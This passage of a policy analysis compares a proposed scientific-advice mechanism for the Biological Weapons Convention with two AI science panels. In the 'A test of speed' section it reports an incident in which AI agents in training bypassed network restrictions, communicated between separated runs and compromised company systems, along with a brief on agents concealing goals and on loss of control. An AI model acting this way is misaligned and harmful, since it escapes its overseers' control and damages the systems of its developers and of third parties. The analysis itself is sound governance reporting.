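Bencini, on his last working day in Geneva, said he was still optimistic but warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". He thought states would then be back where they were in 2021, before they agreed to create the Working Group, and would not repeat the effort. Guthrie also doubted that many governments would pay for another four years of talks after a failure.

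Some individual delegates, though not whole delegations, had begun to talk about moving the effort to a different forum. Guthrie suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol would be an obvious choice. The Protocol bans the use of biological weapons, so scientific advice to help investigate alleged attacks could fit under it. Because it has no equivalent of Article X, states would not have to negotiate a matching cooperation mechanism. But it does not ban developing or stockpiling the weapons, and advice limited to alleged use would miss much of what the science mechanism is meant to cover, such as early warning about new techniques. Countries that value Article X would also have little reason to support the move.

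An agreed report would not guarantee a working mechanism in 2027 either. Under one plan discussed in February, the mechanism's chair would compile a list of Reporting Committee members before the Review Conference, but there can be no chair until a conference creates the mechanism. Meyer told delegates in August that they might need special arrangements for the 2027 conference's decisions to take effect immediately. Otherwise some decisions might have to wait for the next conference, in 2032.

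The Working Group's tenth and last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with the report still not adopted. *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres, in a video message, urged delegates to strengthen the treaty and warned that advances in AI were increasing the risk that biological weapons would spread. The session was due to end on 11 December. The Meeting of States Parties, scheduled for 14–16 December, was to set the dates of the 2027 Review Conference.

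## How the AI science panels work and how they compare

Governments set up the two AI bodies much faster than they have negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention's science mechanism. The interim version of the International AI Safety Report came out six months after the summit that announced the report, and the UN AI Panel published its first report ten months after the resolution that created the panel. Neither body advises the parties to a treaty, and neither needs every government's agreement before it publishes.

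### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* began at the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where governments wanted a shared account of advanced AI's capabilities and risks. According to the UK government's page on the report, Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. The interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. Because AI was advancing quickly, Bengio's team issued two shorter updates before the second edition in February 2026.

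More than 30 people wrote the second edition and jointly had "full discretion" over its content, with Bengio taking final responsibility (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists commented on early drafts. A later draft went to senior researchers, civil society groups, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and an Expert Advisory Panel. The writers decided which comments to accept.

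Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, nominated representatives. They gave only technical feedback, so they could not block a finding. The report also makes no specific policy recommendations, which gives governments less to object to.

The 29 countries include China, India, Brazil, Kenya, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine, but not Russia or the United States. The United States backed the 2025 edition and commented on drafts of the second edition, but declined to endorse the final version, as Bengio confirmed at the time. Its reasons remain unclear, and the team published without its endorsement. The report still depends heavily on the British government, whose AI Security Institute provides much of the secretariat.

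For 2026 the team narrowed the Safety Report to "emerging risks" from the most capable AI systems, dropping topics such as bias, privacy and copyright but keeping biological risks. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Members of the science mechanism would probably want to study the same evidence, but the Safety Report has no formal link to the Convention.

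### The UN AI Panel

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, UN members committed to creating a scientific panel on AI. The UN General Assembly created it in August 2025 by adopting resolution 79/325 without a vote. The four-page resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), calls for one annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and lets the Panel add thematic briefs whenever it thinks them necessary.

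The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other interested groups at which the Panel presents its report. The Panel's co-chairs can also update the General Assembly up to twice a year.

The Panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The UN held an open call, three UN bodies reviewed the more than 2,600 candidates, and the Secretary-General then chose 40 names. Governments could nominate people, but the Secretary-General only had to give their nominations "due consideration". No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. Candidates had to disclose all conflicts of interest at nomination, and members must keep disclosing them. France asked for a similar check before anyone is appointed to the science mechanism.

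The General Assembly appointed the Panel's members in February 2026, and the United States insisted on a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that the vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate called the Panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, quoted another American official complaining about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members. Ukraine supported the Panel itself but thought the Russian nominee's ties to a state-owned bank might be a conflict of interest. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so neither the United States nor Ukraine could remove individual nominees.

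The Panel first met on 3 March 2026. Its co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. After a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online, the members finished the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, which came out on 1 July. It covers seven domains:

- AI science and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
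- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its findings as a "broad consensus" and says that no member has to endorse every point. The October 2025 draft sets a stricter standard for the Convention's experts. UN staff help with the drafting but report to the Panel on content. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, contributed money or other support.

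The UN AI Panel cannot cover all the biology that matters to the Convention. Resolution 79/325 limits it to the non-military domain, and its members take this to exclude the malicious use of biology and chemistry where it concerns the military. They can study misuse by non-state groups, and they found that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and use bioengineered agents, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. The Convention is mainly a ban on state weapons programmes, so the Panel could not replace the science mechanism.

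### A test of speed

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI was training and testing AI agents (systems that can plan and act with little supervision) on cybersecurity tasks. The agents bypassed network restrictions, communicated between runs meant to be separate, and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) dates the Hugging Face breach to July.

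The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, about two months later, on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), gives neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. The members were more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. They did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, and they reviewed possible safeguards without recommending any.

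If a comparable event had happened in biology in July 2026, and the science mechanism had already been running under the October 2025 draft, the Meeting of States Parties could have assigned the topic in December 2026 and received a report in December 2027, about 17 months after the event.

The draft's faster routes might have helped, though objections could have delayed either one. If a member of the Reporting Committee had put the subject on the agenda of an autumn meeting, the committee could have reported after about five months. With a temporary working group, the normal notice period alone would have taken about as long as the Panel took to publish.

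This comparison somewhat favors the Panel, because the brief it released was an "advance unedited version". Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that thematic briefs undergo less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The Panel also already had evidence, because both companies had disclosed what happened and METR, an independent AI evaluator, had investigated. After a suspicious outbreak, experts might wait much longer for reliable evidence. Still, waiting for scheduled meetings would take up most of the 17 months, however simple the science was.

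The two bodies would produce annual reports about equally fast. The Panel is faster in an emergency because its members can decide for themselves to write a brief.

### The three bodies side by side

The column for the science mechanism follows the October 2025 draft and the changes that delegates provisionally agreed in August 2026.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN AI Panel | Science mechanism |
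|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | British commission after the 2023 summit | General Assembly resolution, without a vote | Not yet created; needs consensus at a Review Conference or Special Conference |
| Choice of experts | Britain chose the chair; governments and international organisations nominate advisers | The Secretary-General proposes 40 people and the General Assembly appoints them | Each government names one Review Group expert; the Review Conference selects up to 25 for the Reporting Committee |
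| Choice of questions | Chair and writers, within the summit's mandate | The Panel, outside military matters | States Parties, with experts able to propose topics |
| Government control of the text | Comments only | None | No formal approval, but government-nominated experts adopt the reports by consensus |
| Frequency | Editions in January 2025 and February 2026, with two updates between them | Annual report, plus briefs when needed | Annual reports, plus occasional temporary groups |
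| Main audience | Governments, especially at AI summits | Global Dialogue and General Assembly | States Parties every year, with a five-year compilation for the Review Conference |

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments much more control than any of these. They help define its questions, and they review its drafts and approve its summaries for policymakers line by line. Scientists remain responsible for assessing the evidence. A government will find it hard to dismiss a sentence it has approved. But an IPCC assessment cycle takes six to seven years, and Oweke adds that approval has become more difficult as climate change has become more politicised. The Convention's experience with MX2 suggests that line-by-line approval would work badly there.

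The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed an advisory council for the UN AI Panel that could amend the report and would approve the final version. The council would aim for consensus but could decide by a two-thirds majority, which would have avoided the veto. The General Assembly did not adopt the idea. The same arrangement for the Convention would require States Parties to accept voting, which they have always avoided.

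### Why the AI bodies could start sooner

The decision rule probably explains most of the difference. Britain could commission the Safety Report without anyone else's permission. The General Assembly created the UN AI Panel without a vote, but when the United States objected to the appointments six months later, the other members could outvote it. Under the Convention's practice of consensus, that objection alone would have blocked the appointments.

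Outvoting a government has a drawback, however. According to the Panel's preliminary report, the United States accounts for 75 per cent of the computing power among the world's top 500 AI supercomputers. The government with the most influence over leading AI developers has therefore rejected the body that is supposed to advise it. If States Parties adopt the science mechanism by consensus, no government will have formally opposed it at the start.

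The AI panels were also easier to set up because they are not tied to a treaty. If Bengio's team concludes that a kind of model is dangerous, that does not put any state in breach of a treaty. If the Convention's science mechanism found that a technique has few peaceful uses, the finding could be used to accuse a state of a violation or to argue over an export licence. Governments therefore have more reason to fight over who writes the mechanism's findings and how. The UN AI Panel was also part of a package, since the same resolution created the Global Dialogue and promised attention to developing countries' needs, but that package did not cover export controls. The Convention has the advantage that its Review Conferences are legally required to consider new science, while no treaty requires governments to consider the findings of either AI body.

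Work on biological weapons also involves more secrecy. The two AI bodies mostly bring together existing research, much of it public. Experts on biological weapons would have to consider whether describing a dangerous technique clearly might help someone use it. Some would come from defence laboratories and might not be free to share what they know. The General Assembly spared the UN AI Panel many of these problems by excluding military uses of AI from its work.

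The AI bodies have more trouble getting information from companies because a few firms build the most advanced models and control much of what outsiders can learn about them. METR's investigation gave the Panel some independent evidence about the Hugging Face breach, but the brief still relied partly on what the two companies had disclosed. Bengio and colleagues also draw on companies' own analyses for some evidence on AI-assisted cyberattacks. Biology is spread across many more countries and institutions, so the science mechanism would depend less on a few firms. But it would face the same problem when studying AI tools for biology.

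### Criticisms of the AI bodies

Oweke is mainly concerned with the balance between science and politics. Too much government involvement can damage scientists' credibility, but if governments have no part in the work, they may ignore it. During the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to give the Panel some administrative guidance and have more say in nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they passed a vague resolution that did not explain how the Panel would set its rules of procedure.

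Britain tried to deal with this at the appointment vote by urging the Panel's members to agree on and publish rules for writing reports and handling disagreements. Eight months later, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) still criticized the Panel's "structural opacity" in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*.

Oweke also doubts that the Panel can resist influence from industry, because four of its 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies. In the Panel's defence, people who work at such companies know things about advanced AI that outsiders do not, and four members cannot push through a text that the other 36 reject. All members have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. Without published procedures, though, outsiders cannot easily judge how well these protections work.

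In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to the definition of AI in the UN AI Panel's preliminary report. In 2019 the OECD defined AI systems as working towards "human-defined objectives". It dropped "human-defined" in 2023, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 also left it out, but still calls AI systems "designed". The UN AI Panel describes systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning designers or objectives. Salvaggio fears that this omission will carry over into policy and make it harder to hold developers responsible.

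The definition is a loose introductory description with no legal force. Elsewhere in the report, as Salvaggio acknowledges, the members blame harm mainly on "design and deployment decisions". His objection would matter more if a government copied the definition into law. The science mechanism is less likely to face this kind of dispute, because the Convention already defines biological weapons by the purpose people have for them.

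Tucker and colleagues make a related criticism of the September brief. They argue that OpenAI's agents did what the company had built them to do, and that the Panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical problem with the model. They would put more weight on legal liability, and they object to passages that attribute motives to the agents based on text the agents produced.

The members did name poor cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, and they discussed liability, including the difficulty of proving what caused a loss. A company can also be careless with a system that its training has made unreliable, so the two explanations are compatible. The critics' objection to the wording is stronger. The brief notes that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are only shorthand for behaviour, but it also says that agents "willingly" took a risk for the benefit of the group.

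The two AI bodies also overlap. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, two more members of the UN AI Panel were senior advisers on the 2026 Safety Report, and the Panel's preliminary report cites the Safety Report repeatedly. Governments should therefore not treat agreement between the two bodies as two fully independent opinions.

Bengio and colleagues answer that they narrowed the Safety Report partly to complement the UN AI Panel, which covers many more subjects. But the Panel then chose loss of control for its first brief, and the Safety Report already has a section on that. A better argument for keeping both is that they have different strengths. The UN AI Panel reports to every UN member state and has members from Russia and the United States, neither of which nominated advisers for the 2026 Safety Report. The Safety Report does not need the General Assembly's support, so it could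 continue if the Assembly ended the Panel.

### Influence on governments

Governments have at least paid attention to both bodies. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) records a 20 February 2026 discussion of the second Safety Report, in which Singapore's minister Josephine Teo and the director of Britain's AI Security Institute took part. The UN AI Panel released its preliminary report just before the first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Two days after the September brief, Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI and international security.

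None of these events shows that a government changed a decision because of either body. Such an effect would be hard to prove, since governments also get evidence from companies, the press and their own institutes. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans to publish its next annual report in time for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The General Assembly can decide whether to continue the Panel when it reviews the Global Digital Compact at its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027.
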